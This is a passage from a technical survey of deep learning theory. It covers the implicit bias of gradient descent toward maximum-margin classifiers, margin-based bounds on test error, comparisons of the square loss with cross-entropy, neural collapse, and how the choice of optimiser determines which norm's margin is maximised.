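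Vardi and colleagues also give an example in which no unit has negligible weights, which answers the possible objection that trained networks seldom contain such a unit. It has four units and the four points (0, 1), (1, 0), (0, −1) and (−1, 0), all with label +1. Each unit starts out pointing at a different point and, by symmetry, keeps pointing at it. The limit has a squared norm of 8. Turning all four units slightly in the same direction lets each one also contribute to the output at a neighbouring point, so the squared norm can fall. The limit is not a local optimum because each unit is exactly perpendicular to its neighbours' points, where the ReLU has its kink.

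Ruling out such kinks helps in shallow networks but not in general. The table lists what holds for the limit of gradient flow once the loss is low enough for the KKT theorem to apply. "No kinks" means every hidden unit has a non-zero input on every training example.

| Network | Condition on the limit | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, linear, any depth | None | Global optimum |
| Fully connected, ReLU, two layers | None | May not be a local optimum |
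| ReLU, two layers, no shared weights | No kinks | Local optimum, perhaps not global |
| Convolutional, ReLU, two layers | No kinks | May not be a local optimum |
| ReLU, three or more layers, some connections missing | No kinks | May not be a local optimum |

Convolutional networks, which do best on photographs, are among those not guaranteed to reach a maximum margin. However, most of these counterexamples use a specially chosen starting point, and only the two-unit example has been proved to be able to arise from random initialisation. The counterexamples show that the KKT theorem alone cannot establish a maximum margin, but they don't show how often training fails to reach one in practice.

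### Cases where training does reach the largest margin

In the two-point example, no unit could move to where it was needed. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks* (Chizat and Bach, 2020) removes this obstacle by letting the number of hidden units go to infinity. One can then describe the network by how its squared weight norm is spread over the directions a unit can have. The output is linear in this distribution, though not in the weights, so the maximum-margin problem becomes convex.

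Their theorem concerns gradient flow with an exponential-type loss when the initial units cover every direction. If the normalised distribution and the relative weights of the examples in the gradient both converge, the limiting distribution has the largest possible margin. The coverage matters because units that all start out identical remain identical, and the limit is then usually not optimal.

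Chizat and Bach assume both kinds of convergence and leave proving them as an open problem. They also don't say how many units or how much time is enough. Their theorem requires a smooth activation such as the squared ReLU. For the ordinary ReLU they have a weaker result, which replaces the finite training set with a continuous distribution of data and needs an extra assumption they call "arguably too strong". Ji and Telgarsky later extended the approach to finite networks, but the width must be exponential in the number of inputs.

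Other proofs allow any width but restrict the data. *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) uses the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a constant between 0 and 1 instead of setting them to zero. The data are linearly separable and symmetric, meaning that for every input x the training set also contains −x with the opposite label. On such data the classifier with the largest margin is linear, because replacing each hidden unit with a pair that has opposite weights makes the output linear without lowering the normalised margin.

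Some KKT points on symmetric data have non-linear boundaries and smaller margins, so the proof must track training from the start. While the weights are tiny, the outputs are all close to zero, so the examples count equally. Each unit turns towards the average of the label-adjusted inputs or directly away from it. From then on, the network behaves like one with two units, which reaches the largest margin. With m units and sufficiently small initial weights, this happens with probability at least 1 − 2^(−(m−1)), which is 99.8% for ten units.

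The result is fragile. Lyu and colleagues prove that adding three well-chosen points to any linearly separable dataset makes training converge to a linear boundary with a suboptimal margin. All three points have label +1. One lies far out in the direction of the best linear classifier and pulls the units towards that direction early in training. The other two lie far to either side and only just above the boundary, like the two points in Vardi and colleagues' example. Separate units could fit these two with a wider margin, but training has already aligned the units.

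*The Inductive Bias of ReLU Networks on Orthogonally Separable Data* (Phuong and Lampert, 2021) deals with ordinary ReLUs under a stricter condition on the data. Any two inputs with the same label must have a positive inner product, and any two with different labels must have an inner product of zero or less. Every training example could then serve as the weight vector of a linear classifier that separates the data. If the initial weights are small and balanced between the layers, the hidden units form two groups. One group converges to the maximum-margin direction for the positive examples alone, and the other converges to the maximum-margin direction for the negative examples alone. The network learns a function that two hidden units could compute, however many it has. Lyu and colleagues show that every KKT point in this setting has the largest margin.

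Phuong and Lampert tested the prediction by training a network with 100 hidden units on 500 artificial examples in 20 dimensions, using random batches and finite steps. After training, the first layer's weight matrix had an effective rank of two, and most units had a correlation above 0.9 with the predicted direction. *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* proves that gradient flow produces neural collapse on the same kind of data.

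In high dimensions, random inputs tend to be nearly perpendicular to one another. For such data, *Implicit Bias in Leaky ReLU Networks Trained on High-Dimensional Data* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2022) proves that gradient flow on a two-layer leaky ReLU network reaches a maximum-margin solution. The solution's weights have rank at most two, and its decision boundary is linear and close to that of the best linear classifier. With gradient descent and small initial weights, a single step drastically reduces the rank.

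*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Two-layer ReLU and Leaky ReLU Networks* (Kou, Chen and Gu, 2023) extends the analysis of gradient descent to ordinary ReLUs. For these networks, the stable rank, a version of the rank that discounts weak directions, stays below a constant. In the limit, all the training points also have the same normalised margin.

These results for finite networks explain how a network with far too many weights can end up as simple as one with one or two units. But in each case the training data were linearly separable, so the results do not explain how networks handle data that need a complicated boundary, such as photographs.

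### From a margin to a bound on test error

Suppose now that a network does have a large normalised margin γ. For a two-layer ReLU network without biases, trained on n random examples whose inputs have length at most R, a standard argument gives

test error ≤ 2R/(γ√n) + √(log(1/δ)/(2n))

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here γ is a level chosen in advance, and letting the data decide it makes the bound slightly worse.

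The first term comes from the Rademacher complexity of networks whose full weight vector has length 1. Scaling the weights to this length makes the smallest margin equal to γ. A hidden unit with incoming weights w and outgoing weight v contributes at most |v|‖w‖R to the output, and |v|‖w‖ is at most ½(v² + ‖w‖²). Since the squared weights sum to 1, the sum of |v|‖w‖ over all the units is at most ½, however many units there are. The Rademacher complexity of these networks is therefore at most R/√n. The first term of the bound is twice this complexity divided by the margin.

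The number of weights does not appear in the bound, so a bound of this kind could in principle explain why extra units do no harm. Doubling the normalised margin reduces the first term as much as quadrupling the number of examples. However, with R = 1 and γ = 0.1, it takes 40,000 examples to reduce the first term to 10%.

Bounds for deeper networks also divide by a normalised margin, with further factors for depth and architecture. Lyu and Li trained a four-layer network on MNIST's 60,000 images. Even with R and all the constants set to 1, its bound of 1/(γ√n) is 72 after 38 epochs and 3.5 after 10,000. An error rate can't exceed 1, so neither value is informative. The bound also falls twentyfold while the measured test error rises from 0.7% to 0.9%.

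Chizat and Bach use a bound of the same type to show what training the hidden layer can add. They suppose that the labels depend on only a few directions in the input space. Project the inputs onto r dimensions so as to keep the two classes as far apart as possible, and let Δ be the smallest distance between points of different classes. For the infinitely wide network with the largest margin, the main term of the bound is then roughly

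C(r) · (R/Δ)^((r+3)/2) / √n

where C(r) is an unspecified constant. (The true exponent is slightly larger.) If one trains only the output layer and leaves the hidden layer at its random initial weights, the result is a kernel SVM, a maximum-margin classifier that is linear in fixed features. The same bound then holds only with r equal to the full number of input dimensions.

Their experiments used networks with up to 1,000 hidden units and inputs whose first two coordinates determined the label; the other coordinates were noise. With 15 dimensions and 256 examples, R/Δ is about 15.5. Without its constants, the formula gives about 59 for training both layers and about three billion for training only the output layer. Training both layers gave a lower test error, so the bounds rank the two methods correctly, but they are too large to be useful as estimates of the error.

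A margin might still track test error across networks even if the bounds are loose. Lyu and colleagues cite an empirical study by Jiang and colleagues (2020), which compared many complexity measures and looked for causal links to generalisation. The results were positive for the margin normalised by the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights and the norm used in the maximum-margin problem. The results were negative for the spectral norm, which measures how much a weight matrix can stretch a vector.

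This supports the margin account better than the bounds do, though the choice of norm evidently matters. A measure that helps rank different networks may still fail to predict what happens as a single network trains longer, as in the runs by Lyu and Li.

### Stability bounds for stochastic gradient descent

Bounds based on Rademacher complexity apply to every network in a class at once, an approach known as uniform convergence. Ma, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks*, consider this approach inadequate for deep learning and turn instead to stability against changes in single training examples, to which Poggio and colleagues had also appealed. They bound the expected gap between test loss and training loss, both measured after scaling the weights to length 1. For n examples and T steps of one random example each,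 the bound is proportional to

T^(m/(m+1)) / n

where m depends on the amount of label noise, the smoothness of the loss and the step sizes.

Earlier stability proofs for non-convex training needed step sizes that shrink like 1/t, which makes training too slow in practice. For networks of order 3, Ma and colleagues allow step sizes that shrink only like 1/√t. This works because the effective step size for the weight direction is the step size multiplied by ‖θ‖^(L−2), which can shrink like 1/t even if the step size does not.

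The main theorem uses the loss max(0, −u), where u is the margin. This loss has no tail, because it is zero for every correctly classified example. It also has the opposite effect on the weights. Under gradient flow, Euler's identity gives

d/dt (½‖θ‖²) = −L · Loss

so misclassified examples shrink the weights, and correctly classified ones leave them alone. Once the network has fitted the data, training stops, and nothing drives the margin wider. The bound extends to powers of this loss and some other functions, but its argument relies on homogeneity and not on an exponential tail.

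It also does not cover the networks that raised the puzzle. Ma and colleagues assume noisy labels and require the training loss, measured at weight length 1, to stay above half the lowest loss that any weights could achieve on new data. A network that fits every noisy label violates this condition. The permitted amount of training can also be small. In their worked example, which uses a simple artificial loss, m is at least 34. The gap is then guaranteed to vanish only if T grows more slowly than n^(1+1/m), which for 50,000 examples is about 1.4 passes through the data.

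### Accurate but fragile networks on clustered data

One can also derive low test error directly from the KKT conditions, without using the margin. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) does this for two-layer ReLU networks with biases in the hidden layer, which are still homogeneous. Safran, Vardi and Lee had already used a similar strategy for networks with a single input variable.

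The data form k clusters in d dimensions. Each cluster has a single label, and the cluster centres lie at distance √d from the origin and are nearly perpendicular to one another. By the theorem, if d is sufficiently large and there are at least k(log d)² training examples, then with high probability every KKT point has a test error close to zero. This holds for any number of hidden units, whether or not the KKT point is a local optimum. Up to logarithmic factors, no smaller number of examples could work, since no method can learn a cluster's label without an example from that cluster.

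The proof starts from the KKT condition that each hidden unit's weights are a weighted sum of training inputs. Frei and colleagues show that every cluster has a similar total weight in these sums. A new example has a large inner product with the training examples in its own cluster and only small ones with the rest, so that cluster determines the sign of the output. The argument depends on correct labels and does not cover the test error of a network that also fits incorrect labels, which are noise.

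A counterpart to this theorem shows that networks at KKT points can be much less robust than the data allows. Since the clusters lie at distances of order √d from one another, no classifier can withstand changes to its inputs much larger than √d. Frei and colleagues construct a network that achieves this order of robustness, with one hidden unit per cluster. But if each label has a fair share of the clusters, then at every KKT point a change of order √(d/k) is enough to flip the classification of most new examples. If k grows like √d, for instance, making d ten thousand times larger increases the distance between clusters a hundredfold, but increases the change that is enough to flip most classifications only tenfold.

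The same direction, up to sign, works for nearly all inputs and for every network that satisfies the KKT conditions. It is the sum of the cluster centres, each multiplied by its label. A small step along it moves the input slightly towards every cluster with one label and away from every cluster with the other, and these small effects add up.

A simplified example shows why small weights favour such networks. It has 100 clusters in 10,000 dimensions, 50 for each label, with exactly perpendicular centres, and it ignores the spread within each cluster. It compares two networks that classify every centre correctly. One has a hidden unit for each cluster, as in the construction by Frei and colleagues. The other has one hidden unit per label, whose incoming weights point along the sum of that label's centres.

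| Network | Squared norm at margin 1 | Normalised margin | Smallest change that reaches the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit per cluster | 200 | 0.005 | 71 |
| One unit per label | 0.28 | 3.5 | 10 |

The robust network places its boundary halfway between clusters. This requires every unit to have a negative bias, which keeps the unit inactive until the input has moved much of the way to its cluster. The biases make up about half of the squared norm and the outgoing weights nearly all the rest, because a smaller bias would require a larger outgoing weight to keep the margin at 1. The other network needs no biases and has a normalised margin about 700 times larger, yet an input change one seventh the size reaches its boundary. The normalised margin measures the output relative to the size of the weights, whereas robustness depends on distances between inputs.

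Lyu and Li's lower bound on robustness divides the normalised margin by a measure of how fast the output can change with the input, but the maximum-margin problem maximises only the margin. In the example, the network with the larger margin also has an output that changes faster, and the two networks differ by a greater factor in this rate of change than in margin.

Their finding that longer training made MNIST networks more robust is consistent with the theorem, because they compared earlier and later stages of the same training. A network trained on clustered data may also become more robust over time. But it approaches a KKT point, and on data with many clusters neither longer training nor a wider network can make that limit as robust as the data allow.

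## From 2020: the square loss as a test of the claim

The proofs for homogeneous networks require a loss that keeps falling as the margins grow, but the square loss stops changing the weights once every output equals its label. If networks generalise because an exponential-type loss keeps enlarging their weights, they should do clearly worse on new data when trained with the square loss. The MIT group's narrower 2020 conjecture concerned the norm of the solution, not its test error.

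### Hui and Belkin's 28 comparisons

*Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy* (Hui and Belkin, 2020) compared the two losses on 28 tasks in language, speech recognition and vision. Each task paired a standard network with a standard dataset. Hui and Belkin took the networks and their settings from papers that had tuned them for cross-entropy, and averaged the results over five random starting points.

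For the square loss, they raised the learning rate and removed the softmax, the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities. For most datasets with 42 or more classes, they also rescaled the loss so that the target for the correct class was 15 or 30 instead of 1.

By their count, the square loss matched or beat cross-entropy in 22 of the 28 tasks, including 12 of the 14 language tasks and seven of the eight speech tasks. The table shows some of the error rates in per cent. In the last column, training with the square loss stopped after the number of epochs that had suited cross-entropy.

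| Task | Network | Square loss | Cross-entropy | Square loss, same epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | BERT | 16.2 | 17.9 | 16.4 |
| MRPC | LSTM+CNN | 26.8 | 30.6 | 27.5 |
| enwik8 (characters and word pieces in Wikipedia) | Transformer-XL | 23.3 | 22.5 | 23.3 |
| Librispeech (words in audiobooks) | VGG+BLSTM | 9.8 | 10.6 | 10.3 |
| Librispeech | Transformer | 9.4 | 9.2 | 9.4 |
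| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 4.1 | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 23.8 | 23.9 | 24.0 |
| ImageNet | EfficientNet | 25.4 | 23.0 | 25.4 |

In about two thirds of all comparisons, the two losses gave results within half a percentage point of each other, so the overall result is closer to a tie than to a win for the square loss. Results with the square loss also varied less between starting points in 21 of the 28 tasks.

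Cross-entropy did slightly better in vision, but Hui and Belkin warned against reading much into this. The difference was large only for EfficientNet, and the other vision results were close enough to depend on details of tuning. The settings may also have put the square loss at a disadvantage on Enwik8, one of the two language tasks on which cross-entropy won. Enwik8 has 204 classes, but the list of settings shows no rescaling for it.

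The comparison is an imperfect test of the theory. Most of the networks were not homogeneous. Training with cross-entropy stopped once validation accuracy had not improved for five epochs, perhaps long before the margin, which widens slowly, could grow enough to matter. Six of the language tasks started from BERT, a language model pretrained with cross-entropy, and in one speech model the square loss replaced only part of the original loss. Still, if good predictions depended on an exponential tail, some sign of this should have appeared across so many tasks.

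Ryan Rifkin had already compared the square loss with the hinge loss, then the usual choice for classifiers, in his 2002 thesis. He found that the two performed essentially the same on a wide range of problems.

### When every example is a support vector

The square loss pushes every label-adjusted output towards exactly 1, whereas in the hard-margin SVM only the support vectors have outputs of exactly 1. The two methods can therefore give the same solution if every training example is a support vector.

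This is the case in the two-point example, (2, 0) and (0, 1), where both margins equal 1 at the SVM solution (½, 1). Under the square loss, gradient flow from zero gives

w₁ = ½(1 − e^(−8t)) and w₂ = 1 − e^(−2t)

so the direction tends to (1, 2), just as it does under the exponential loss. It also gets there much sooner. At t = 1 the normalised margin is 0.029 below its maximum of 0.894, a shortfall that the exponential loss needs until about t = 10,000 to match.

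Adding an easy example can make the SVM and square-loss solutions differ. The point (4, 0), for instance, has an output of 2 at (½, 1). It doesn't change the SVM solution, but the square loss penalises any output above 1. The square loss is now minimised at (0.3, 1), which has a normalised margin of only 0.57.

With more weights than examples, the square loss and the SVM can again have the same solution. Suppose each of the three examples has an extra input of size s that is zero for the other two, which brings the number of weights to five. Gradient descent on the square loss from zero then finds the minimum-norm solution, w = Σ αx, with every output equal to 1. If none of the coefficients α is negative, this solution also satisfies the KKT conditions of the SVM, so it is also the SVM solution.

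| Size s of the extra inputs | Coefficient α of the easy example | Margin, square loss | Maximum margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.741 | 0.770 | 0.983 |
| 1 | −0.143 | 1.128 | 1.195 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.754 | 1.754 |
| 3 | 0.019 | 2.329 | 2.329 |

When s is small, the square loss gives the easy example a negative coefficient, which holds its output down to 1. From s = 2 onwards, the example needs a positive coefficient to reach an output of 1, and it becomes a support vector.

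Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues (2021) proved in *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes* that this happens with high probability for linear models with Gaussian inputs, provided the weights sufficiently outnumber the examples. Such inputs are nearly perpendicular in many dimensions, so each has a large component that the others hardly share, like the extra input above. Gradient descent on the logistic loss then leads to the same classifier as gradient descent on the square loss from zero weights.

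The researchers had first noticed the effect in a small experiment with 32 evenly spaced training points, 16,384 sine and cosine features and 10% of the labels flipped. When they made the features shrink slowly enough with increasing frequency, every point became a support vector. When the features shrank faster, so that a few low frequencies dominated, the two solutions differed.

They also distinguish the loss used in training from the one used to judge the result. In the example with s = 3, suppose a new example is at (0, 1) and its own extra input did not occur in training. The output is 0.1, which has the right sign and so classifies the example correctly, but is hardly a better estimate of the label 1 than zero. Muthukumar and colleagues prove that, in a range of models, the minimum-norm solution classifies new examples well but has a squared error close to that of always answering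 zero. A solution found with the square loss can therefore classify well even when it is useless for estimating numbers.

They consider the usual margin-based explanation misleading in such cases. In their experiments, margin-based bounds on test error gave no meaningful results for models with many more weights than examples. The equivalence applies only to linear models, where training can't change the features.

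### One ReLU under the square loss

Even a single ReLU breaks the link between the square loss and the minimum-norm solution. Vardi and Shamir (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, studied the model f(x) = σ(w·x), trained by gradient flow from zero weights. One of their training sets has three examples, where γ is a positive number:

| Input | Target |
|---|---|
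| (3, −1, 0) | 16 |
| (4, 2, 0) | 18 |
| (0, γ, γ) | 0 |

Every weight vector (5, −1, s) with s ≤ 0 fits these targets exactly, because the ReLU turns the third example's negative value into zero. The shortest such vector has s = 0, but training ends with s at about −0.04 when γ = 1 and between −0.22 and −0.20 when γ = 5.

This happens because the second weight rises early in training before it falls. The first two examples initially pull it up, which gives the third example a positive output. Since the third example's target is zero, gradient flow pushes the third weight down. Later the second weight falls towards −1 and the third example's output becomes zero. From then on the example has no effect, and the third weight stays below zero.

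Changing γ changes which of these vectors training finds, but not which of them fit the data. Suppose some function of the weights described the implicit bias, so that training always ended at the exact fit where this function was lowest. The function would then have to be equally low at the endpoints for γ = 1, 2 and 5. Rotating the inputs rotates the endpoints, and scaling the targets scales them. Vardi and Shamir combine these facts to prove that the function must have the same value at every non-zero weight vector, so it can't determine which exact fit training reaches.

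"Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss" also reaches a similar conclusion for a hidden ReLU with an outgoing weight. A function of the weights can express only the preference for layers of equal norm, and the norms can be equal without being small. This second result depends on an assumption about where training ends, which the paper supports with simulations but does not prove.

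In the example with γ = 5, however, the final weight vector is less than 0.1% longer than the shortest exact fit. In general, if gradient flow from zero converges to an exact fit, the norm is at most twice the minimum. Because a ReLU never decreases as its input grows, gradient flow never increases the distance between the weights and any exact fit. The final weights are therefore no further from the shortest fit than zero is, and the triangle inequality gives the factor of two.

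For one ReLU, the square loss approximately favours small weights, which is enough for standard bounds on test error if small weights can fit the data exactly. The impossibility theorem makes the bias harder to describe but does not show that the bias leads to worse predictions. It also does not rule out a description that depends on the training data as well as the weights.

### The MIT group's revised account

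The experiments by Hui and Belkin led the MIT group to study when the square loss should work well for classification. *Dynamics in Deep Classifiers Trained with the Square Loss*, published in 2023, again separates each layer's norm from its direction. As before, ρ is the product of the norms, and f̃ is the normalised network's output multiplied by the label. With a penalty λρ², gradient flow changes ρ at the rate

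dρ/dt = 2(μ − ρ(M + λ))

where μ is the average of f̃ over the training examples and M is the average of f̃². The model assumes that normalisation keeps every layer except the last at a fixed norm.

At an exact fit without a penalty, ρf̃ = 1 for every example, so a smaller ρ means a larger normalised margin f̃. The group argues that if training starts with a small ρ, ρ grows until training reaches the first exact fits, which have small norms. If training starts with a large ρ, an exact fit is usually close by, and training stops there.

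A network with two hidden units shows the difference. Both units are active on the only training example, x = 1 with label +1. The first unit has incoming and outgoing weights p and p, and the second has q and −q, so the output is p² − q². Under gradient flow, p grows and q shrinks at the same relative rate, so pq stays constant whatever the loss. Each layer has norm √(p² + q²), so ρ = p² + q².

| Initial p and q | Loss | Output | ρ | Output divided by ρ |
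|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | Square, end of training | 1 | 8.06 | 0.124 |
| 0.2 and 0.2 | Square, end of training | 1 | 1.003 | 0.997 |
| 2 and 2 | Exponential, during training | 10 | 12.8 | 0.781 |
| 2 and 2 | Exponential, during training | 100 | 100.3 | 0.997 |

The largest possible value in the last column is 1. Under the square loss, only the small start comes close to it. Under the exponential loss, the large start does too, because the output keeps growing while pq stays the same. Ordinary weight decay is another way to get close to 1 under the square loss, since it makes pq shrink exponentially and so removes the wasteful second unit.

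The revised account therefore replaces a sharp contrast between the losses with a list of conditions. Under the square loss, small initial weights can bias training towards a small norm, and weight decay with normalisation makes this bias more reliable. The group does not prove that training finds the smallest possible ρ. Its argument assumes that training converges and avoids poor local minima and saddle points.

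The group tested the theory on two classes of CIFAR-10, with 10,000 training images. When they replaced between 20% and 80% of the labels with random ones, fitting the data required a larger ρ, and the test error rose with it. Among networks trained on correct labels with weight decay, larger margins went with slightly lower test accuracy across four initial scales. Without weight decay, there was no clear relation. The margin can therefore reflect a large difference in the data but fail to predict small differences between networks.

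Much of the improvement in the group's bound on test error comes from the architecture. Written as an ordinary weight matrix, a convolutional layer contains a copy of its filter for each patch of the input, so its norm is the filter's norm times the square root of the number of patches. A bound for dense networks multiplies these larger norms across the layers. The group shows that, if the patches do not overlap, the bound can use the norms of the filters instead. For a six-layer network with 64 inputs and filters of size two, the group's formulas give a bound about 1,400 times smaller.

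This reduction comes from each filter acting on only a small patch, not from the square loss. Even with this reduction, the bound for a six-layer network with about 3.5 million weights was roughly ten times too large to be informative.

### Neural collapse under different losses

The group's equations also suggest why the two losses could lead deep networks to similar solutions. For fixed directions of the weights, the best value of ρ is μ/(M + λ). Substituting it into the penalised square loss gives

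(σ² + λ) / (μ² + σ² + λ)

where σ² = M − μ² is the variance of f̃ across the training examples. If the network is flexible enough, the lowest loss has σ = 0 and the largest possible μ. Every example then has the same normalised margin, and that margin is as large as possible. In the linear model, the two losses agreed for the same reason.

Neural collapse, which came up earlier with quasi-homogeneous networks, is a more detailed version of this pattern. Papyan, Han and Donoho described it in 2020 in networks trained with cross-entropy. Call the values in the last hidden layer an example's features. As training continues past zero training error, four things happen:

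- NC1: the features of all training examples in a class converge to the class average.
- NC2: the class averages, measured from their common centre, become equally long and point as far apart as possible. With K classes, the cosine of the angle between any two is −1/(K − 1), so with ten classes the angle is about 96 degrees.
- NC3: the last layer's weight vector for each class aligns with that class's average.
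- NC4: the network assigns an example to the class with the nearest average.

*Are All Losses Created Equal* (Zhou, You and colleagues, 2022) studied neural collapse under four losses: cross-entropy, the square loss, focal loss and label smoothing. Focal loss gives less weight to examples that the network already classifies confidently. Label smoothing moves a small part of the target probability from the correct class to the others, so, unlike cross-entropy, it reaches its minimum at finite scores. With ten classes and 10% smoothing, the loss is lowest when the correct class's score exceeds each of the others by about 4.5.

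Their theory treats the features as variables that training can set freely, instead of as the output of earlier layers. They prove that, with weight decay, equally many examples per class and more feature dimensions than classes, every global minimum is a collapsed solution for cross-entropy, focal loss and label smoothing. Earlier work had analysed the square loss in the same way.

Zhou and colleagues trained Wide ResNets at four widths on CIFAR-10. The best and worst losses differed by 1.04 percentage points in test accuracy for the narrowest network trained for 100 epochs, and by 0.36 points for the widest trained for 800. The ratio of within-class to between-class variation was about a thousand times larger in the narrow, briefly trained network. Wider networks and longer training also improved accuracy under every loss. They conclude that one loss outperforms another mainly when a network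 is too small, or trains too briefly, to reach the collapsed solution.

All these runs used weight decay, an explicit penalty on the weights. They show that several losses work about equally well with this penalty, but not how the losses compare without it.

Guo, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing*, found a more consistent difference. They trained ResNets on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10 for 800 epochs, with weight decay but without data augmentation. Label smoothing gave a lower test error than cross-entropy and produced neural collapse faster and more completely. This fits poorly with the claim about exponential tails, because label smoothing, the loss with a finite minimum, did better.

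Guo and colleagues suggest that spreading the classes apart (NC2) helps generalisation, while too much shrinkage within classes (NC1) harms it. Their results fit the claim about shrinkage poorly, since label smoothing increased both the spread and the shrinkage and still lowered the test error.

Neural collapse also occurs in networks trained on completely random labels, where there is nothing to generalise. The MIT group's analysis predicted this, and experiments confirmed it. The group concludes that neural collapse has no direct relation to generalisation. The collapse of the training features explains how different losses can reach the same kind of solution, but not why that solution works for new images.

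### Similar accuracy, different features

Losses that give equal accuracy can still produce different networks. In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (2020), Kornblith, Chen and colleagues tuned the settings for nine losses and regularisers and trained eight ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with each. They then tested whether the features helped with other image collections, such as photographs of food and cars. In one test they kept the features fixed and trained only a new linear classifier, and in another they trained the whole network further on the new task. The table shows accuracies in per cent for four of the nine losses and regularisers.

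| Loss | ImageNet | Food, fixed features | Cars, fixed features | Average of eight tasks, whole network retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy with softmax | 77.0 | 74.6 | 60.3 | 86.2 |
| Binary cross-entropy for each class | 77.9 | 73.4 | 56.1 | 86.3 |
| Cross-entropy on normalised features | 77.9 | 62.0 | 36.7 | 85.1 |
| Square loss | 77.2 | 39.8 | 15.3 | 85.6 |

On ImageNet, the square loss and cross-entropy gave statistically indistinguishable results, which agrees with Hui and Belkin's ResNet-50 result. On a new task, the square loss did far worse than cross-entropy with fixed features, but most of the difference disappeared when the whole network was trained.

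Kornblith and colleagues traced the difference to the later layers by measuring how similarly two networks represented the same images at each layer. Through the first two thirds of the layers, the networks were similar regardless of the loss, and they differed consistently only after that. The losses that beat ordinary cross-entropy on ImageNet also separated the classes more strongly in the last hidden layer. This separation removes variation within each class, including details that don't matter for ImageNet labels but help tell one model of car from another.

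The loss therefore influences what a network learns, but mostly in its last layers and with little effect on ImageNet accuracy. This limits how much of that accuracy the loss can explain. Every network in the comparison was a ResNet-50 trained on the same images, so the early layers may be similar because of the architecture, the data or both.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

By 2026, researchers commonly treated the square loss as a workable alternative to cross-entropy. *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (2026), for example, describes the two as performing comparably in classification. *Super-fast Rates of Convergence for Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) proves that the test error of networks that minimise the square loss can fall quickly as the training set grows, and offers this as support for the results of Hui and Belkin. The theorem assumes that one label is clearly more likely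 than the other for almost every input. It concerns networks that minimise the loss, with or without a penalty, so it doesn't depend on any implicit bias of gradient descent.

*SGD in Multiclass Logistic Regression* (2026) helps to explain why Hui and Belkin had to remove the softmax. In a noiseless linear model with K classes, combining the square loss with a softmax multiplies the speed of learning under cross-entropy by

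K/(K − 1) · p(1 − p)

where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct class. At the start p = 1/K, so this factor is also 1/K. With 1,000 classes, learning begins a thousand times more slowly. An unfavourable comparison of the two losses may therefore reflect slow training instead of a worse final solution.

The choice of loss affects the course of training. *Sven* (2026), which introduces an optimiser of that name, compares MNIST runs that differed only in the loss. The derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights had a different structure under the square loss than under cross-entropy, though this alone does not show which network predicts better.

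*Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) tests versions of cross-entropy that normalise the features and the class weight vectors, so that only the angles between them matter. These losses gave higher accuracy than ordinary cross-entropy in every case tested, using ResNet-50 on ImageNet datasets and ResNet-18 on CIFAR. Lengthening the last layer's weight vectors can't reduce such a loss, so that layer lacks the growth the margin theory relies on. Constraining the layer explicitly apparently works at least as well as relying on the implicit constraint.

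*Comparing Classification and Feature Learning by Analyzing Their Loss Functions* (November 2026) compares ordinary and binary cross-entropy, both exponential-type losses, on two ResNets, a DenseNet and a vision transformer. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, both losses led to neural collapse, and binary cross-entropy usually got there faster. On CIFAR-100, the measures of collapse, especially NC2 and NC3, did not approach zero under either loss with stochastic gradient descent, but they did with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (2026) focuses on this dependence on the optimiser.

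## From 2018: how the optimiser changes which margin is maximised

A margin is informative only relative to the size of the weights. The theorems for gradient descent measure that size by the L2 (Euclidean) norm, which is the ordinary length of the weight vector. Other options include the L1 norm, the sum of the weights' absolute values, and the L∞ norm, the largest absolute value. Each norm has its own normalised margin and maximum-margin problem.

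Without an explicit penalty, the optimiser determines which norm applies. In the work of Rosset and colleagues, the penalty determined it. The loss function can't determine the norm in either case, because it depends on the weights only through the network's outputs.

### One training example, three directions

Suppose we train a linear classifier on a single label-adjusted example, (2, 1), starting from zero weights. Under the exponential loss, the negative gradient is always a positive multiple of (2, 1), so gradient descent moves the weights in that direction. Sign descent uses only the sign of each derivative, so it changes both weights by the same amount and moves along (1, 1). Coordinate descent changes only the weight whose derivative is largest in magnitude, so it moves along (1, 0). The table gives the normalised margin of each direction under each norm.

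| Optimiser | Direction | L1 margin | L2 margin | L∞ margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate descent | (1, 0) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Gradient descent | (2, 1) | 1.67 | 2.24 | 2.50 |
| Sign descent | (1, 1) | 1.50 | 2.12 | 3.00 |

Each optimiser maximises the margin for one norm but not for the others. The classifiers also disagree on some new inputs. At (−1, 1.5), gradient descent's direction outputs −0.5 and sign descent's outputs +0.5.

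All three methods are forms of steepest descent, which takes the step that lowers the loss most, to first order, among all steps of a given length. Measuring length with the L2 norm gives gradient descent. The L1 norm gives coordinate descent, and the L∞ norm gives sign descent.

Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) proved in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* that the pattern in the table holds generally for linear classifiers. On separable data with the exponential loss, steepest descent with suitably small steps reaches the maximum margin for its own norm from any starting point. For coordinate descent, this recovers the known result about boosting, although steps that fully minimise the loss along a coordinate can lead to a different direction.

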